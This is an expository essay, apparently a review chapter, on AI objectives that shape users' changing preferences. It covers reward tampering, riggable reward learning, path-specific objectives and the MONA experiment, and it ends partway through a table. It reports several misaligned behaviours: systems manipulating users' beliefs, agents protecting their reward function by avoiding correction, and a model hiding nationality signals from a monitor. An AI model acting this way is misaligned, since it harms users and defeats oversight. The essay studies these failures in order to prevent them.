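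A system can also lock in someone's preferences without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that plays the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* with a person. Players carry onions to pots and finished soups to a counter, and the person comes to like whichever task they do. The share of their liking that goes to onions, θ, starts at 0, and each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1, so the first onion takes it to ½. A player with θ = ½ will deliver more onions and fewer soups, which is worse by the player's original standards. The robot therefore has a reason to stand between the player and the pot, even when putting in the onion would raise the team's score, and the player never finds out that they might have liked onions.

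But people sometimes want others to hold them to an earlier preference. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, so an assistant that gives in at the first such request is not much use to her. Pettigrew retells a more dramatic case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian count and socialist signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, now thoroughly bourgeois, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the other from it, so Parfit concludes that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person she made her promise to.

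The count foresaw the change in himself, thought it would be a corruption and asked for help against it. Charlie and the *Overcooked* player did none of these things. Initial reward uses the person's original preferences in all three cases, so it can't give special weight to a request to be held to them.

### Derek the would-be poet

Optimizing initial reward can also lead an AI to change the person, which this objective was supposed to prevent. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* to show this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

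Ambitious Derek gives a life of poetry a high score, so an assistant that optimizes initial reward pushes him into it and keeps him there. This turns him into unhappy Derek, who scores each further step at −10. A score of −10,000 would not change the plan, because initial reward never uses unhappy Derek's scores. Derek no longer has his original preferences, and he gets no benefit from his new ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. They do not think real-time reward is the correct standard either, but they find it undesirable to make someone permanently miserable for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

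An assistant that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist but leaves Derek alone. One that maximizes final reward encourages Derek to write poetry at every step except the last. He then gives up poetry, and his old ambition to be a poet returns. Because he judges the whole period at the end, when he admires poets but is no longer one, he gives it an excellent score even though he was miserable for nearly all of it.

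A designer might try to repair initial reward by having the assistant relearn Derek's reward function each morning and plan the rest of his life by it. This is close to Parfit's present-aim theory, under which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to later aims. This assistant would stop pushing Derek once he was unhappy. But if his ambition came back when he stopped writing, the assistant would start pushing again the next day, and Derek could spend years repeatedly starting and quitting poetry.

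### Whether abandoned wishes still count

Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was young. He wrote that this desire "was not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want to later. After losing the desire, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. If he was right, an assistant should give earlier preferences no weight unless the person still holds them, and judging by initial reward becomes harder to defend each year.

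Pettigrew disagrees, and argues by analogy with cases that involve two people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours in hard jobs to pay for the schooling of Roshni's mother, and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother, who has since died, wanted Roshni to go to university. If Roshni is almost undecided and lets her grandmother's wish decide the matter, nobody would call that a mistake. Blandine's past selves did something similar for her. For years she practised her instruments, saw less of her friends than she would have liked, and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Pettigrew thinks that she may reasonably give her earlier selves' wishes some weight because their sacrifices won her the university place, and that people in such positions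 are sometimes obliged to do so.

An obvious reply is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that Blandine is best thought of as a group of her selves at different times. Each earlier self held its values for as long as it existed, just as the grandmother did. Anyone who thinks of a person as a single thing that changes its mind will find this less convincing. Even if the argument works, it supports giving past preferences only some weight, far less than the complete control they have under initial reward.

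Some apparent changes of preference are lapses. In one example, Bill, a lifelong atheist proud of facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Parfit and Griffin used a case like this to show that past values matter. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values may not have changed at all, and that fear has interfered with how they usually guide his actions. Economists often describe temptation as a brief change of preference, but that makes it hard to explain why a tempted person feels torn.

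Each time Alice asks for a burger, her values may have changed or she may only be tempted. If she is only tempted, her present values still support the diet, and the assistant can refuse without appealing to her past values. A method that learns a reward function from her requests would record a new θ in either case.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal considers values from different moments. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, he explains that the present self decides on behalf of a collective of past, present and future selves, and will eventually pass that power to the next. It should therefore consider the others' values, though it may be allowed to favour its own.

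The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ_s P(s) [ α_s,1 U_s,1(w_s) + … + α_s,n U_s,n(w_s) ]

Here s is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and P(s) is the probability the person now assigns to s if they choose a. The world that results is w_s, and U_s,i(w_s) is how much the self at time i would value it. The weights α determine how much each self counts and add up to 1 for each s.

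Aneri, for example, is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values a life in the police at 2 and a life in conservation at 6. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, as studies of police recruits suggest, and will then value her life at 18. If her future self's values get weight w and her present self's get 1 − w, conservation is worth 6 for any w, and the police is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w.

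| Weight on the future self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 |

She should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

Bob's case works the same way if each of his selves scores the whole trajectory. Let w be influenced Bob's share of the weight if the system converts him. Conversion then scores 100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100 per step, and leaving him alone scores 10, so conversion scores higher if w is above 0.55. If the Bob at the start of each step gets equal weight, w is ½ over two steps and ⅔ over three. The system therefore starts converting him once the trajectory is three steps long, as it does under real-time reward.

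Equal weights also favor adapting to bad circumstances. Suppose someone lives in an oppressive society and values it at 1. Through activism she could turn it into a society she would value at 3 now and later, or she could learn to love it as it is, at 10. Averaged over one past, one present and one future self, activism is worth 3 and adapting is worth (1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 4. Pettigrew calls the conclusion that she should adapt monstrous in some cases. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values differ more from the person's present values, at least on the matters the decision affects.

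This suggestion protects natural Bob, since influenced Bob wants the opposite and would get very little weight. It doesn't help a Bob who starts out influenced. Stopping the content would then earn −100 per step from the present Bob and 10 from the natural Bob he would become, while continuing would earn 100 from Bob at every step. Stopping would be worse under any choice of weights, because even if natural Bob had all the weight, it would earn only 10. This result depends on measuring both Bobs' preferences on one scale, as real-time reward does. Pettigrew accepts that his method needs such a scale and spends a chapter on how to construct it.

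The most common complaint about the proposal is that it leaves open the hardest part, which is how to choose the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the theory imposes no rational constraint on them except that they add up to one. In her example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, although he knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says he should commit, because his present self deserves more weight. Fernanda, in contrast, wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the retired Fernanda, because her values are morally better. The theory permits that weighting along with nearly any other,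 so it offers limited guidance. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

In *Time Biases*, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan argues that people should care as much about their distant future selves as about their present ones, according to the LessWrong article *Book review*. This partly supports giving present and future preferences equal weight, but a person can care equally about how a future self fares without giving equal weight to what that self values. For example, a parent may care as much about a child's life as about their own and still overrule the child about bedtime.

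Carroll and colleagues call Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but have two worries. If the person resets the weights at every decision, the resulting plans may be inconsistent, with one day's decisions undoing the previous day's. They also doubt that weights and utilities are separate. When natural Bob gives −100 to a future in which he is a happy conspiracy theorist, that number presumably already reflects how little he values that future self's happiness. Giving influenced Bob a low weight as well would then count the same disapproval twice.

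An AI assistant could avoid the inconsistency by fixing the weights once and keeping to them, which is easier for a machine than for a person. But the weights would then be the ones Bob held when they were fixed, which brings back the problem with initial reward.

The advice can also change with how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. "Becoming a parent" may rank above "not becoming a parent", but rank below it when divided into "parent of an introvert" and "parent of an extrovert". Pettigrew concedes that this problem is widespread. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This is demanding for a person, and probably more so for the designer of an assistant with millions of users.

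### Preferences nobody can foresee

All these calculations assume that someone knows how the later person will score things. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul denies this for a large class of decisions. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about, so they cannot know beforehand how much they will value the result. Paul concludes that they have no rational basis for the decision, at least if being rational means weighing how much they would value each outcome. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had similarly argued that a big decision changes the basis on which a person could judge it.

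Pettigrew replies that uncertainty about one's future values can be handled like any other uncertainty. A person facing a choice can assign probabilities to the ways their values might develop, using evidence about people who have already made the same choice. Paul objects that this would be an inauthentic way to decide, because the person would be relying on facts about others instead of consulting their own outlook.

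The ignorance this argument describes is less of an obstacle for an AI system than for a person. A prospective parent knows only their own experience firsthand, but a widely used assistant may have talked with thousands of people before and after they had children. Carroll and colleagues sketch a learning procedure based on this idea. It groups people by cognitive state, learns one reward function for each group, and uses records of many people to estimate how they move between states. This works only if people in the same state share a reward function and change in the same ways, which is a strong assumption about something as personal as parenthood.

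The difficulty about authority remains even with better prediction. An assistant could predict with complete confidence that Bob will love conspiracy theories, and natural Bob could accept the prediction and still be appalled by it. If anything, accurate predictions make matters worse under final reward, because the system can use them to find the change that will leave the user most satisfied.

### Idealised preferences

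Privileged reward lets the designer pick the right answer directly. If θ* is natural Bob, the system leaves Bob alone, and if θ* is unhappy Derek, it leaves Derek alone. Both results seem right. But natural Bob comes before the influence and unhappy Derek comes after it, so the designer needs a reason other than timing for choosing them.

Learning methods that assume Boltzmann rationality already rely partly on privileged reward, because they infer one reward function from a person's inconsistent choices. A single reward model fitted to the answers of many raters in many moods can also amount to privileged reward, with a θ* that blends their preferences and may not match anyone's. Carroll and colleagues think such a blend is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's different states by accident.

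Philosophers have tried to say what θ* should be. Roderick Firth's answer would be the *ideal observer*, a judge who is omniscient and omnipercipient, meaning able to picture every possible experience fully. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for advanced AI. This is what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished they were. His proposal concerns people collectively, but the same idea can apply to one person. Bob's θ* would be the state he would reach if he knew all the facts and had thought everything through.

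This has an advantage over the other standpoints because it allows Bob to be wrong about his own good at every moment of his actual life. It explains why influenced Bob's enthusiasm doesn't settle what is good for him, since he might lose it if he knew the facts. It could also explain why many people side with energised Diana, if she sees her situation more clearly than tired Diana does.

An idealised Bob who knows everything might have odd tastes. He would have no use for a news feed, for example, so his preferences for himself might give no reason to provide the ordinary Bob with one. The usual solution is to ask what the idealised Bob would want for the ordinary Bob. The DR-MDP can represent this because each R_θ also scores steps at which the person is in a state other than θ.

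It is harder to say what the idealised Bob would think, because nobody can ask him and the system has to predict his answers. When the ordinary Bob protests, the prediction may be wrong, or he may be protesting because he knows less than the idealised Bob. A designer who relies heavily on idealised preferences therefore loses some of the ability to learn from the user's complaints.

There may also be more than one idealised Bob. Natural Bob and influenced Bob wish to be different kinds of people, so becoming "more the person he wished he were" could lead them to different values even if they learned the same facts. Their idealised versions would be sure to agree only if some values were objectively correct and clear thinking led everyone to them. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution to the problem of changing selves, and rejects it because it requires an implausibly strong view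 of how objective values are. For someone who holds that view, the only difficulty is finding out what the values are.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the more radical proposal that, because preferences change, a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with any version of the user's preferences. A good human assistant can help an employer whose wishes change without first deciding which of the employer's selves has authority. But the proposal still needs an account of what a good assistant would do when Alice asks for the burger.

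Even a system using the correct θ* could still change people. Suppose that a fully informed Derek would still think a poet's life worth the misery. The assistant would then push the actual Derek into poetry and keep him there over his daily objections. It could do so by honestly encouraging him or by quietly turning his friends against his other plans, and both methods would earn the same score unless R_θ* penalised the second.

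## Keeping the target out of the system's control

Under real-time and final reward, a system gains from converting Bob because its actions determine which reward function will score it. Some researchers therefore look for a target that the system cannot steer, whichever of Bob's selves it comes from. If an assistant can't make its task easier by changing what counts as success, a high score is better evidence that it is doing what somebody wanted.

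*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out this condition for a system that learns its reward function while acting on it. Developers usually finish the learning before the optimising starts. An assistant that keeps updating its model of Alice does both at once, so anything it does to score well may also change what it learns about her.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

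The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives a reward of 1. The learning process stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child knows about the parents.

- Suppose the parents agree, and the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. The process is *uninfluenceable*.
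- Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is ½ whomever the child asks, so the child can't make the easy target more likely. The process is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career, so the process is not uninfluenceable.
- Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Choosing a parent now amounts to choosing a career, and the process is *riggable*.

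For the exact definitions, let μ be an environment, which here means a pair of answers the parents would give. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after h. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that, for every h and R,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

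The target then depends only on what the world is like, and the history matters only as evidence about that. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and after any partial history.

The case of the independent parents shows why the two properties differ. Suppose a rule η existed for this case. When the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B without knowing what the father would have said, so η must assign R_B to the world in which she would say "banker" and he would say "doctor". When the father says "doctor", the same reasoning shows that η must assign R_D to that same world, which is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

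Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because how a person collects evidence doesn't change what they should expect to conclude on average. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of environments, that makes the same predictions and has the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

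The replacement can look strange, though. For the child with independent parents, its target is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D in the world where both parents would say "banker", and ½R_B + ½R_D in the world where they would disagree. Neither is a plausible account of what the child ought to want. But after the mother says "banker", the two worlds are equally likely, and the targets average to R_B, as they should.

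### What a system does with a target it can steer

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays. If the program plays white, its reward function rewards a white win, and if it plays black, its reward function rewards any other result. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function has probability ½ whether or not the program swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program gets the most expected reward by swapping the functions and then losing.

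By the partial converse, this policy is also optimal for some uninfluenceable target. Being uninfluenceable is therefore not enough to make a target good, and the rule η must also be one that somebody would endorse.

A riggable process can also lead a system to choose one policy when another is guaranteed to give a better result by every reward function the process could produce. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose that, for the child who knows that the parents disagree, asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both reward functions, since it yields 9 instead of 10 by R_B and 0 instead of 1 by R_D. Real-time reward leads to the same mistake with the man who prefers honesty in both moods but gets flattery.

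The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. A process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions (one that preserves weighted averages) makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore behave sensibly with its original reward functions but stop doing so when a designer substitutes others, even if the way it learns stays the same.

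Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid. The money is one square north of the agent, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns a reward of 1 under R_D, and every move subtracts 0.1. The standard learner adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives R_B and R_D equal weight until then. A second, counterfactual learner uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had walked straight to her, which the experimenters treat as the true target.

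| What the parents would answer | Standard learner, by its own target | Standard learner, by the true target | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, career unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only a visit makes R_B count in full. In the second row, it avoids both parents and goes straight to the money, because half of 10 is more than all of 1. An assistant would behave similarly if it stopped asking Alice about her diet because a clear answer would rule out the easy orders.

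In the third row, the standard learner asks the father because he is closer, and it goes to the wrong square whenever the mother would have disagreed. That square is wrong only if her answer is treated as the correct one, and nothing in the example makes his worse. The second row is stronger evidence because the parents agree and the learner acts against both.

### Counterfactual targets

The counterfactual learner illustrates a general remedy. Suppose people tell a new system to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The system can't affect what that function is. If they tell it to maximise the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. But if they tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour had they never switched the system on, it again can't affect the target. It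 can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been inside.

Any learning process can be repaired like this. The designer picks a default policy π and sets

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

so that the target in each environment is what the process would have learned if the system had followed π.

Applied to a person whose preferences develop over time, this idea gives one of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare, which they call *natural shifts reward*. It scores step t with the reward functions the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

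Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here π_noop is the policy of never acting. Unlike initial reward, this rule lets Bob outgrow his views, provided he would have done so anyway, but it excludes any improvement that only the system could bring about. For example, the therapy chatbot would keep serving Charlie as he would have been without therapy. Derek is no better off than before, because without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious non-poet who wants to be pushed into poetry.

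The larger drawback is that an uninfluenceable target is hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, since a system that affects people can affect the modifications they make. The designers of an uninfluenceable target must therefore settle nearly everything in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Suppose the assistant teaches Alice to read nutrition labels, and she then tells it to change her diet. Under a counterfactual target, her request matters only as evidence of what she would have wanted without the assistant. Since she would never have learned to read the labels without it, the assistant may disregard a request that most people would call well informed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify,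 but they don't offer one.

### Systems that protect or replace their own reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study a system that can change its own reward function. In their grid-world example, the designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the software initially rewards it for collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

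One repair is to have the system judge every future plan by its current reward function, as the assistant that relearned Derek's preferences each morning did. The result depends on whether the system accounts for later changes to its own aims. If it does, it avoids the user so that it will still be collecting rocks tomorrow. This is lock-in again, except that the system causes it by protecting its own software. If it plans as though its aims will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

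Everitt and colleagues show that a system of the latter kind has no incentive to influence its reward function, assuming that rewards depend only on the state of the world and that the reward function affects the world solely through the system's actions. The second assumption is reasonable for a file on a computer, but it fails for preferences in a person's head, because people act on them. The robot in *Overcooked* blocked its partner for this reason, since a partner who liked onions would have delivered fewer soups.

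Another fix treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and everything the user says as evidence about it. This learner goes to the user straight away. It needs a model of how people's messages relate to what they want, but it can't check that model against data because it never observes the intended reward. If the model is wrong, the learner may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. Everitt and colleagues add that such a system has an incentive to gather information, which might extend to interrogating the user by force. The method also assumes there is one fixed reward function to discover, which is a problem for a person like Alice.

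### Removing the incentive to change a person

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a test for whether a system stands to gain from controlling a particular thing, such as a user's opinions. The test uses a causal influence diagram, which has one node for the system's decision, others for its utility and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows from causes to effects. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if it could change its expected utility by choosing how its decision affects X separately from how it affects everything else. Such an incentive is possible in a given diagram if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility.

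The posts a content recommender chooses affect users' opinions, which in turn affect what they click, so a recommender rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to control those opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect its reward. But if the model learned from long sessions in which earlier posts had already changed people's opinions, its predictions would include the influence they were meant to exclude. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

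Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this approach to many steps. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Political beliefs are an example. Their objective scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward if the delicate part Z develops as it would under a default action ā, while everything else responds to a. The system calculates as if its actions had no effect on Z.

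They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary learner pushes the person. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking the short way, so it takes the long way. A designer could get the same result here by penalising the push, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender of this kind would not try to convert Bob, but it would serve him conspiracy content if he arrived already converted.

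Freezing a model of the user's preferences and using counterfactual reward functions are both special cases of the path-specific approach, with different choices of the default. All of them require someone to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. No experiment can measure the path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions, so designers have to estimate it in a simulation.

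### Influence without an incentive

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, which assumed that users grow more interested in the topics they see. Training the recommenders on path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

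The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare such preferences to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not through fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this way, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender could radicalise this user simply by recommending what interests them. Stability is hard to prove, and a single example is enough to disprove it.

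Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that counts these side effects. Let ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁) be the sequence of a person's cognitive states. The distribution P(ξ^θ | π_noop) is the person's *natural reward evolution*, and it serves as the inaction baseline. A policy π *influences* the person's reward function if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

and an objective creates an *influence incentive* if this holds for every policy that is optimal under it.

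The two definitions give different answers in Derek's case. An assistant that maximises initial reward gains nothing from making him unhappy, as long as his unhappiness doesn't affect how much he writes, so by the causal test it has no incentive to control his feelings. But every optimal policy makes him a poet, and being a poet makes him miserable, so by Carroll and colleagues' broader definition the objective creates an influence incentive. The broader definition is a safer starting point for judging whether the assistant is misaligned, because Derek is miserable whether or not his misery increases the assistant's reward.

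Its breadth is also a drawback. Any difference from the baseline counts as influence, however small or welcome, so a good tutor influences every pupil. Which influence is welcome has to be decided separately. The baseline can also be hard to define, since it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean for a news feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues accept this difficulty and advise more caution about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

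A designer could go further and forbid influence outright, by maximising real-time reward only over policies that don't change how the reward function would naturally evolve. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this constraint is to do nothing.

### Limiting how far ahead the system plans

Changing Bob lowers reward at first and raises it later, so stopping the system from looking ahead might be enough to prevent the change. Under the rule that Carroll and colleagues call *myopic reward*, the system maximises R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) at each step and ignores everything afterwards. It leaves natural Bob alone, since a reward of 10 is more than −100, and keeps a converted Bob converted, since 100 is more than −100.

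Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of the horizon, any of which may occur in a given case.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes N steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to manipulate them into a new preference, a system that plans fewer than N steps ahead can't carry out the whole plan in training.

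A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for the reward it initially loses. By the theorem about one-way changes, influence is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon whenever it raises the average real-time reward per step. The size of the initial loss doesn't matter, because its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The theorem also assumes only two cognitive states and predictable transitions. It doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he can change back, but the calculation gives the same result for him.

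The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a recommender with a longer horizon can take into account the clicks it would lose later by influencing users. Clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 3 clicks and an ordinary video 2, but seeing clickbait once permanently reduces these to 1 and 0. A myopic recommender always shows clickbait and gets 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 clicks over ten steps. One that plans for all ten steps shows ordinary videos until the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose, and gets 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

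No single planning horizon therefore removes every incentive to influence people. The timing of ratings also matters. If Bob rates each post only after it has influenced him, even a system that plans one step ahead gains by converting him, as it did under final reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of short horizons without the short-sightedness. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step i, training maximises only

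r_i^I + r_i^A

where r_i^I is the immediate reward and r_i^A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance. The authors prove that, when choosing action i, the system has a control incentive on the resulting state and on these two rewards, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them.

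They tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. In one task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The task was built so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more warmly or more coldly depending on nationality, and then to act on the tone. With MONA and the same rewards, it did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

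The result depended on the approval being a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signalling returned. The same problem arises for assistants if developers ask users how things turned out, because that feedback again rewards the assistant for changing the users.

MONA does not stop a system from manipulating its overseer within a single step. The paper says MONA can't cure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A shorter horizon also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In the paper's three-step example, planning one step ahead earns the maximum of 91 and planning two steps ahead earns −91, so moving from two steps to three would be an improvement.

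If Alice is the overseer, MONA removes the assistant's incentive to make her easier to please next month by soothing her today. Her preferences may still change after she approves a hundred suggestions one at a time, and she will then judge later suggestions by her new preferences.

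## Deciding which influence on a person is acceptable

People go to tutors and therapists in order to change, whether by learning fractions or overcoming a fear. Successful tutoring or therapy also changes how a person's preferences develop, so a rule against all influence would prohibit an AI system from doing what its users wanted. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason for building educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

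A useful rule has to allow good therapy without allowing what Alice's assistant does. Suppose Charlie switches from the chatbot that encouraged his unhealthy patterns of thought to a better one, which explains its method and asks him every week to compare his gloomy predictions with what happened. After three months, he has given up most of the patterns. Alice's assistant has soothed her worries until she is happy to live on fast food. Both people have changed a great deal and are satisfied with the result.

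### Keeping to the person's natural path

Three of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare judge a system against the inaction policy π_noop. One is natural shifts reward, which scores each step with the reward functions the person would have had by then anyway. Another, *constrained real-time reward*, lets people score each step in the state they are actually in, but permits only policies that leave the sequence of their cognitive states as it would have been:

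maximise E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Under both rules, the system leaves natural Bob alone. Without the system, he would stay in his natural state, so the natural shifts reward uses only natural Bob's scores. Under the constraint, the system can't gain from converting him, and an unconverted Bob scores the content at −100.

The rules differ if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. Left alone, he would be in his influenced state for the first step and in his natural state from then on. Constrained real-time reward makes the system stop at once, because one more item would delay his return to his natural state. The total over three steps is −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. Natural shifts reward uses influenced Bob's scores for the first step and natural Bob's for the others, so the best plan is to show the content once and then stop, for a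 total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

One extra item may not matter much. But if the system makes a new plan every day from Bob's current state, each plan starts with Bob already influenced. The system then shows him the content "once" every day, so he never stops being influenced.

Like natural shifts reward, the constraint makes no allowance for Charlie's therapy, because it excludes any therapy that works.

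### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a third rule that permits influence if all of a person's possible selves accept the result. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with R_θ scoring every step. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself by every reward function. A second condition, *Pareto efficiency*, excludes a policy if another unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. The designer therefore can't settle for inaction when such an alternative to it is available. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD.

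The idea resembles a condition in game theory that nobody should be worse off for joining a deal. It also generalises a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges in 2022, which requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Asking them only afterwards, as Paul and Sunstein suggested, can mislead if the nudge manipulated the preferences they judge it by. ParetoUD never adds one self's scores to another's, so the scores don't need a common scale.

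Natural Bob gets 10H if the system does nothing and 10H − 110k if it shows Bob the content on k of H steps. Showing the content even once gives him less than doing nothing, so the system must leave Bob alone, whichever state he starts in.

Taylor's case turns out differently. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to do either. The example comes from Carroll and colleagues, with illustrative scores added here:

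| Who scores the outcome | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 2 |
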